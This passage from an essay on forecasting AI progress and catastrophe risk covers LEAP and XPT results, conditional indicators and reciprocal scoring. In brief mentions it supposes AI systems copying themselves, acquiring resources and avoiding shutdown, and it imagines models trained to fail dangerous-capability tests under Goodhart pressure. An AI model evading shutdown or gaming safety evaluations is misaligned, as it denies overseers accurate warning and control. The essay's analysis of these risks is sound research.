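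It is less certain that superforecasters did worse than experts. Superforecasters' forecasts were about the same as experts' on FrontierMath and slightly higher on the length of tasks. Murphy and colleagues did find that superforecasters usually expected less progress where the two groups differed, but the differences were small.

Forecasters look far too cautious if the questions are mostly about mathematics and revenue, but may not if they are about jobs and public opinion. They did well on benchmarks that had a recent score and a deadline a year away, and badly on the same kind of benchmark over longer periods. They also underestimated revenue in both reviews. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on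 employment or economic growth, and the AI Digest respondents expected public concern to rise about three times as high as it did.

### The Millennium Prize question

Benchmark scores rise gradually, so forecasters have a trend to follow, but LEAP also asked about an event with no precedent. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of the other six or "substantially assist" in solving it. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the answers that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

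| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts | If solutions came once every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more | 9% |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more | 19% |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more | 46% |

Murphy and colleagues say that superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts' for all three dates. For 2030, the median was 20.5% for superforecasters and 20.4% for experts.

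The last column assumes that the pace since 2000 continues, which was one solution in 25 years, found entirely by human effort. Its figures for 2027 and 2030 almost match the median expert's forecasts. Many people with low forecasts cited the record since 2000 in their written reasons, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

Even this simple base rate depends on the reference class. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, objects that the problems are much older than the prize. If each had been open for about a century, one solution in 700 problem-years would imply only a 2% chance of another by the end of 2027.

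Forecasters also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. In June, the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from producing anything serious on the Millennium problems. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement more weight than any other evidence and forecast a 40% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Many people with low forecasts didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate publicity.

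On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations always have smooth solutions or can "blow up", with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. OpenAI's proof gives an example of blow-up, in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Checking it in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer, took another 17 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

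Quanta Magazine describes earlier results by mathematicians that the agents could build on, including evidence from 2013 that the related Euler equations blow up in a spinning cylinder. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. LEAP's wording allows for this, since it requires only substantial help from AI.

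Hassabis's timing was a couple of months too early, although a different company found the proof. AI researchers were much further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### A correct proof and a "no"

The LEAP question for 2027 may still resolve "no". It depends on credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and resolves "no" without them. The institute's rules for the prize require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 can't meet the two-year condition before late 2028. For the one problem solved earlier, the process took more than seven years, and a similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no" as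 well. (The organisers could accept an earlier statement from the institute as a credible report, even without a prize.)

Mayland noticed the two-year rule in advance and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, remarking that this would "reflect well on my Brier score eventually". The scores for 2027 under the two readings are:

| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the question resolves "no" | Brier score if the September 2026 proof counts |
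|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Resolving the question "no" would give the best score to the person who read the rules most carefully, while scoring forecasts by the proof would reverse the ranking. Both scores measure something real, but the second is better for judging how well forecasters anticipate AI's abilities. If the question resolved "no", anyone who saw only the track record would also miss a serious surprise.

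The same ambiguity makes it hard to say how wrong the panel was. Some people with low forecasts argued that the prize rules made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines nearly impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Their forecasts of 3% or 10% partly reflected those rules, and they may have thought a proof was much more likely. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) question has similar difficulties, because it requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance before 2030 and a median date of December 2035.

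Even if the proof counts, one event to which experts gave 10% does not show that they are badly calibrated. The misses on FrontierMath add to the evidence, but they are closely related to this one, because people who doubted that AI would master very hard exercises also doubted that it would solve open problems.

The outcome also doesn't help anyone choose between superforecasters and experts, because their medians for 2030 were 20.5% and 20.4%, giving a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. It does favour some individuals over others. If both meant the chance of a proof, an expert who said 20% for 2027 gains a factor of almost seven over one who said 3%.

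### What faster progress implies about risk

The superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress could be a reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100. A habit of expecting little change would lower both forecasts, since human survival is the status quo. Their view of the risk also depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. In a survey after the XPT, they gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

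Superforecasters have since become much less sceptical about progress. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, they gave a median 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happened, their median date was 2047. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions and some of the participants differ, but the change is still large enough to matter.

Superforecasters also revised their views more than the experts did. LEAP asked both groups in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. The XPT's extinction forecasts date from 2022, so some superforecasters might well give higher figures now.

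In the follow-up survey to the XPT, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction only about fourfold, to 1%. The experts' median under the same assumption was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without it. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than how quickly AI advances, such as whether people could keep control of these systems, which none of the resolved questions tested.

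The closest evidence is the AI Digest survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI explains that many respondents had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. So forecasters can underestimate dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, which is a reason to take misuse more seriously. But a rating of what a model could help someone do does not measure the probability that anyone will do it, or that billions of people would die.

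The absence of an AI catastrophe so far, despite faster progress than most people expected, is equally weak evidence for the superforecasters. Both groups thought a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely, so even if none happens by then, the odds will shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

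## Can questions that resolve soon stand in for the one that does not?

A few years without an AI catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk, so forecasters have looked for *indicators*, which are events that would provide more evidence and whose outcomes will be known soon. For example, safety evaluators might find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To connect this finding to the danger, a forecaster answers a *conditional question*: how likely is an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the evaluators find this?

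Many indicators that resolve soon have probabilities between 10% and 90%, where a track record can show skill. But it is hard to estimate the probability of the catastrophe from these indicators.

### How much is an indicator worth?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. An indicator has a 30% chance of happening, and would raise that estimate to 20%. The forecaster has then also committed to an estimate for the case where it doesn't happen, because the two cases have to average out to 10%. If r is the missing estimate,

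0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × r = 10%,

which makes r about 5.7%.

One way to measure the indicator's worth is by how much it should improve the forecaster's Brier score on the catastrophe question. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is also the variance of the outcome. After learning the indicator, the forecaster will say either 20% or 5.7%, and the expected score falls to

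0.3 × (0.2 × 0.8) + 0.7 × (0.057 × 0.943) = 0.0857.

Knowing the outcome would reduce the score to zero, so the indicator removes about 4.8% of the variance.

The Forecasting Research Institute does the same calculation with the log score and calls the result the *value of information*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the formula. If C is the indicator and U the catastrophe, it is

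P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the D from the earlier calculation of how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart, with the forecaster's new estimate as p and the old one as q. In the example, the value of information is 0.0216. Knowing the outcome would be worth 0.325, so the indicator gets 6.7% of the maximum.

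The result depends on how likely the indicator is as well as on how much it would change the estimate. All three indicators below start from a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| Chance of the indicator | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of variance removed | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
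| 90% | 11% | 1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The second indicator would be a shocking event, but the forecaster will most likely learn only that it didn't happen.

The forecaster supplies all the numbers in the formula, so the value of information shows what would change that forecaster's mind. Someone with a mistaken idea of how AI could cause a catastrophe will give high values to the wrong indicators.

### Better questions from interviews

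In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting sites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The interviewers repeated this for later dates to build a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each branch shows an event happening or not and how that changes the risk.

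The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They also answered ten of the most popular AI questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table gives the top three of each kind, by average share of the maximum value of information:

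| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, bank accounts, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
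| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Scientists emulate a human brain on a computer | Forecasting sites | 0.23% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

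The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same eight people's quick ratings helped choose the shortlist, while the popular questions were chosen by number of users. People also write questions for forecasting sites because the answers interest them, and rarely because they would be informative about extinction.

Most of the top 2030 question's score comes from one superforecaster, who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 0.5%, but would have raised the risk to 10% if the event happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of this person's extinction estimate came from scenarios in which the event happens. The question scored 25% of the maximum on this person's forecasts and an average of about 0.5% on those of the other seven forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues argue that an outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction in a larger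 one, but eight people are too few to tell whether this one does.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four top indicators. By then their average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the first survey, after two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. The average would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four indicators happened and rise to about 10% if all four did. Even 10% is below the experts' average at the start of the study, which was 17%.

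The most informative questions for the experts resolve late. Their best 2030 question got 1.3% of the maximum, while their best 2070 question, about whether anyone will have built a highly capable AI system that is also aligned with human intentions, got 14.7%. Only five or six experts answered each question, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is expected because an event in 2070 is closer to the outcome in 2100. Relying on such late questions also removes much of the reason for using an indicator, which was to avoid waiting.

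### A search for the question that would settle the argument

A useful indicator might also bring people who disagree closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find one through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" domain experts, who debated online and in moderated video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

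The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Both sides could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

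The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts and selected four for about an hour's work each. The question that did most to bring the groups together was the one about AI systems copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Its effect on the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking was:

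| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%. Combining these gives about 22%, and weighting the two possible gaps accordingly makes the expected gap about one point smaller than it is now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. (In plain percentage points it is about 4.5%.)

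The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant becomes a little less worried. If the evaluators do find these abilities, this pair will disagree more. Other sceptics would react more strongly to that finding. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

The rules of probability limit how much a sceptic can expect to be persuaded. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% cannot consistently give more than a 0.6% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. By contrast, a concerned person at 20% could consistently expect an 80% chance of falling to 0.12%, if they knew of a test that would almost rule out catastrophe when nothing bad turned up. The two sides could therefore agree by 2030 without breaking the rules of probability,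 but none of the participants' questions was nearly that decisive.

Part of the reason may be that the groups disagreed most about what happens later. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median sceptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the median concerned participant's was 2045. Events before 2030 provide little evidence about that difference.

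Several questions that are prominent in public debate had no value to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Participants had only ten minutes for each of these questions, and with 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this meant whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk to at least 5%, and for the concerned group, whether prominent alignment researchers would halve theirs. These questions do resolve, but the answers depend on other people's forecasts, which are just as hard to check.

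### An indicator that resolved

In the studies above, forecasters said how they would react to future events. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues could also observe how people reacted once an indicator resolved. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. It assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several mid-2025 models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks within eight weeks.

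Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the trial's two groups was not statistically significant. If the groups were about the same size, there were roughly four successes with language models and five without. These results are enough to reject the forecast of 27%, but not to rule out a modest benefit.

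The superforecasters were closest and the virologists furthest away, although the virologists knew the most about the work. On the XPT's AI questions, by contrast, experts were more accurate than superforecasters. Here the forecasters who expected less from AI did better.

The same people also estimated the risk that an accident or attack would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Active Site wanted them to record how different results would change their estimates, so in the survey they imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

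Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the actual results and gave new estimates. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

The median risk forecast fell by a third, in the direction the respondents had said it would, though by their own figures a result of 5% instead of 25% should have cut it by more than half. But people who expected about 27% of the group to succeed should have begun near 0.7%, and their median was 0.3%, the figure they gave for a poor result. This mismatch is only suggestive, because the hypothetical results came from a later trial and a group's medians don't have to average out as one person's estimates do. Parry and colleagues do not compare each person's stated update with their actual one. The 30 who changed nothing may have thought all along that the trial was irrelevant, or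 they may have failed to make the update they had stated. The respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

Another indicator in the same field resolved the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting skill. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

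The forecasts for the laboratory trial were made later that year, after this condition had been met, but the median risk was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment. But it is a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts predict people's later views. Once an AI system passes a test, people may decide that the test meant less than they had thought.

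Relying on only one of the two indicators could also mislead, because forecasters expected too little from AI on the written test and too much in the laboratory. Both results also go out of date. Participants in the follow-up survey expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030, and we cannot test those forecasts with the 2025 results.

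### The link that nobody scores

The main objection to using indicators as substitutes is that when an indicator resolves, we can score forecasts of it but not the assumed link between the indicator and the catastrophe.

Suppose Dan and Fay both give an indicator a 30% chance of occurring. Dan thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the indicator occurs and 5.7% if it doesn't. Fay's figures are 0.2% and 0.057%. They get identical scores whether or not the indicator occurs, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100. They could agree on a thousand indicators and have excellent records without anyone learning which of them is right about catastrophe.

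There is only weak evidence that people who are good at predicting what AI will do are also good at judging what it will lead to. In the XPT, accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, so at least some of them must be badly wrong about the risk despite having predicted the trial well. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that does well on them should be trusted about 2100.

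A more promising reply is to divide the link into shorter steps and score as many of them as possible. Most participants in the laboratory study thought that success on the core tasks would go with success on a longer and more complete project, which a second trial could check. After the results came out, they also lowered their forecasts for the longer project much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, as they should if the core tasks are more closely linked to the project than to an outbreak.

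The later steps are harder to score. Somebody with the skill would also have to want to cause harm, and then an outbreak would have to spread despite efforts to stop it. The outbreak question resolves at the end of 2028, but one year's result will be almost no evidence about the link. By the formula used for other rare events, it would take about 1,500 to 2,000 independent years to tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.7%, the figures forecasters attached to success rates of 5% and 25%. If the last step is extinction, nobody can ever score it. Questions that resolve soon therefore help most when people disagree about the early steps, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that on AI they disagree more about the late ones.

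Forecasters can also write down their conditional estimates in advance, so that others can check whether they later update as they said they would. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In the surveys by McCaslin and colleagues, the software prompted people to revise answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives an indicator a 30% chance and says it would raise the risk to 20% cannot consistently put the overall risk below 6%. These checks take little effort, and the laboratory study suggests that they would find real inconsistencies. But Dan and Fay would both pass them, because each of them is consistent.

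### Conditions that are never met

Organisers usually cancel a conditional question if its condition never holds, which weakens the incentive to answer carefully. Reporting q instead of the honest answer p adds c(q − p)² to the forecaster's expected Brier penalty, where c is the probability that the condition holds.

The adversarial collaboration asked about two AI disasters before 2030, the second larger than the first. The median sceptic gave a 0.2% chance that both would happen and said that, if they did, the risk of existential catastrophe would rise to 1.3%. A sceptic who believed those figures but carelessly answered 30% instead of 1.3% would have faced an expected penalty of only 0.00016, even if somebody could score the catastrophe question. Yet a government might care most about forecasts like this one, because it would need them in an emergency.

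When forecasters estimate a risk both with and without a policy, at least one of the two estimates can never be scored. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. At most one of these two sets of conditions will exist in 2028, so nobody will observe the difference in risk between them.

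An event can also meet a condition in a milder form than the forecaster imagined. One sceptic in the collaboration pointed out that an AI system might have all three of the abilities in the evaluators' question "but only barely". Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will tend to picture an alarming system, while someone who doesn't will tend to picture one that barely qualifies. Their conditional forecasts are then about different events, even though they answered the same question.

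### Correlation and cause

An indicator can be informative without causing the outcome, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but doesn't cause it. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have treated the indicators as evidence about what kind of world they would be living in.

This is reasonable for forecasting, but it can badly mislead someone choosing a policy. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. A law might reduce the risk, yet its passage could be evidence of higher risk if governments act only when AI looks dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous. Governments regulate it 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. Dangerous AI causes a catastrophe 20% of the time without regulation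 and 10% with it, and harmless AI never does.

| | Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments regulate | 80% | 8% |
| Governments do not regulate | 20% | 4% |

In this example, regulation halves the risk from dangerous AI, but catastrophe is twice as likely in worlds with regulation. An accurate forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at 8% with regulation and 4% without it, and a politician who read those forecasts as advice would vote against a law that saves lives.

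The mistake can also make a policy look better than it is. The median concerned participant put the risk at 25% overall, but at 10% if worldwide corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level. Some of that difference may come from worlds where investors leave because the technology has stopped improving. A government that forced investment down while progress was still easy might reduce the risk by much less.

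To estimate a policy's effect, an organiser should ask what would happen if a government adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger, for instance after a close vote. Forecasters can answer this, but it is even harder to score than the original question.

### When the indicator becomes a target

The link can also change because people are watching the indicator. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. Suppose a government announced that it would restrict any AI system that evaluators found able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Companies would have a reason to make their systems safer, but also to train them to fail that particular test or to choose lax evaluators.

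In the example from the start of this section, an indicator with a 30% chance of occurring raised the risk from 10% to 20%, and its absence lowered the risk to 5.7%. If companies hid half of the bad results without reducing the danger, evaluators would report a bad result only 15% of the time. A clean result would imply a risk of 8.2%, but a government still relying on the original figures would think the risk was 5.7%. The indicator would remove 2.0% of the variance instead of 4.8%.

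Some indicators are harder to manipulate than others. A company can train a model for a published test, but it has less control over a randomized trial that an independent group runs with its own participants. Deaths and large financial losses are even harder to hide, and the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study tended to find concrete harms like these the most informative. But these indicators provide a warning only after people have been hurt.

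## Can forecasters be scored without an outcome?

Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. A forecaster who correctly predicts that humanity will survive until 2100 could be paid then, but at 5% interest a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) doubted that forecasters would be patient enough to wait even until 2030 for payment on a question about travel to Mars, or would trust the organiser to still exist by then.

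Researchers have therefore looked for methods that score forecasts straight away. Most compare a person's forecast with other people's. Another checks whether a person's own forecasts contradict each other.

### Predicting another group's forecast

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, turned this idea into a forecasting method:

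1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast.
3. The organiser pays people according to the squared gap between their prediction and that median, with more money for smaller gaps.

If one team's median for an AI catastrophe is 4%, a member of the other team who said 6% gets a penalty of 0.02², or 0.0004. The organiser can calculate this as soon as both teams have answered.

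If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, a person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the other team's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a stable "Schelling point", an answer people can converge on without communicating.

Other answers can also be stable, however. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They might all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The less-researched answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person always does the serious research, and if everyone who does it reaches the same conclusion.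 The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, because the XPT's two groups still disagreed widely about extinction risk after months of work.

Someone who expects the other team to be wrong has a reason to be dishonest. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. With squared penalties for both, the best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others)/(α + π).

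The two estimates are the same if the forecaster thinks the others are unbiased. Suppose instead that an expert believes the risk of extinction is 3%, expects the other team to say 0.38%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The expert's best report is then (3% + 3 × 0.38%)/4, or about 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to suspect each other of bias. This assumption is plausible for elections, but less so for AI, where skilled people disagree widely.

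A forecaster may also ignore evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But the team's median will hardly move unless many members find the article convincing. A forecaster therefore gets no credit for a correct argument that persuades only a few people.

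### How reciprocal scoring did in tests

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid cases in India. The researchers told one group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In a second group, prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with prizes for accuracy.

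The table gives the median person's error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error across the full range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

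On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than no accuracy incentive (p = 0.001). On the second measure, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03). Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th, and the measure summed the squared distance of each one from the outcome. This measure is flawed because a person gets the best expected score by giving the same number five times, which penalises honest uncertainty. The typical range was wider in the reciprocal group than in the outcome group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

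The experiment wasn't fully reciprocal, because the superforecasters were trying to predict the outcomes, not the other participants' forecasts. This kept the whole exercise tied to real outcomes. In a contest about extinction, neither team would have a scorable outcome to predict.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid. Ordinary scoring was impossible for policies that the government did not adopt. The two teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both teams thought that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

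Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the teams' view that a stay-at-home order was the single most effective policy, although the studies defined such orders in different ways. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%.

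The forecasters also predicted total deaths, a question that did resolve. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by 29 September. A person who foresaw the higher 2021 toll would have done badly under reciprocal scoring if the other team's median was near 110,000.

### Better predictors of others gave lower risks

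Participants in the XPT also predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did so more accurately tended to give lower estimates of existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament.

One reading is that predicting other people takes good judgment, so the lower estimates deserve more trust. The short-term experiment gives this some support, since people who tried to predict the superforecasters' answers also got closer to the truth.

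People also tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose two participants try to guess the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, which was 0.38%, and both guess halfway between that figure and their own view. A person who believes 10% will guess 5.2% and miss by 4.8 percentage points. A person who believes 0.5% will guess 0.44% and miss by only 0.06. Both know the same amount about the superforecasters, but the less worried person appears far more accurate. Guessing too low is also safer than guessing too high, because a guess can't go below zero and so can't be more than 0.38 points too low.

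Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in their 2025 paper on the XPT that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. We would expect this under either reading. However, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk, which counts somewhat against the first reading. If most participants had been very worried about AI, the worried ones might well have been the best at predicting everyone else's forecasts.

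### Scoring against the crowd

*Proxy scoring* does not require forecasters to predict anyone else. They report their own probabilities, and the organiser uses an average of many people's forecasts as a stand-in, or proxy, for the outcome. If q is the forecast and c is the proxy, the penalty is (q − c)². (Witkowski and colleagues subtract this from 1, so that higher scores are better.)

The expected penalty is

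(q − the average value of c)² + the variance of c.

The forecaster cannot change the proxy's variance, so the best report is the proxy's expected value. If the true probability is 10% and the proxy is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the best report is still 10%. If the proxy instead averages 2%, the best report is 2%, even though the true probability is 10%. The rule is therefore proper only if the proxy is unbiased, though the proxy can have a lot of random error.

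A simple average is usually too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads. Each should give a 68% chance of heads on the next toss, but someone who knew both results would say 76%. To correct for this, they *extremize* the average forecast m, which pushes it away from 50%:

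c = mᵃ/(mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ).

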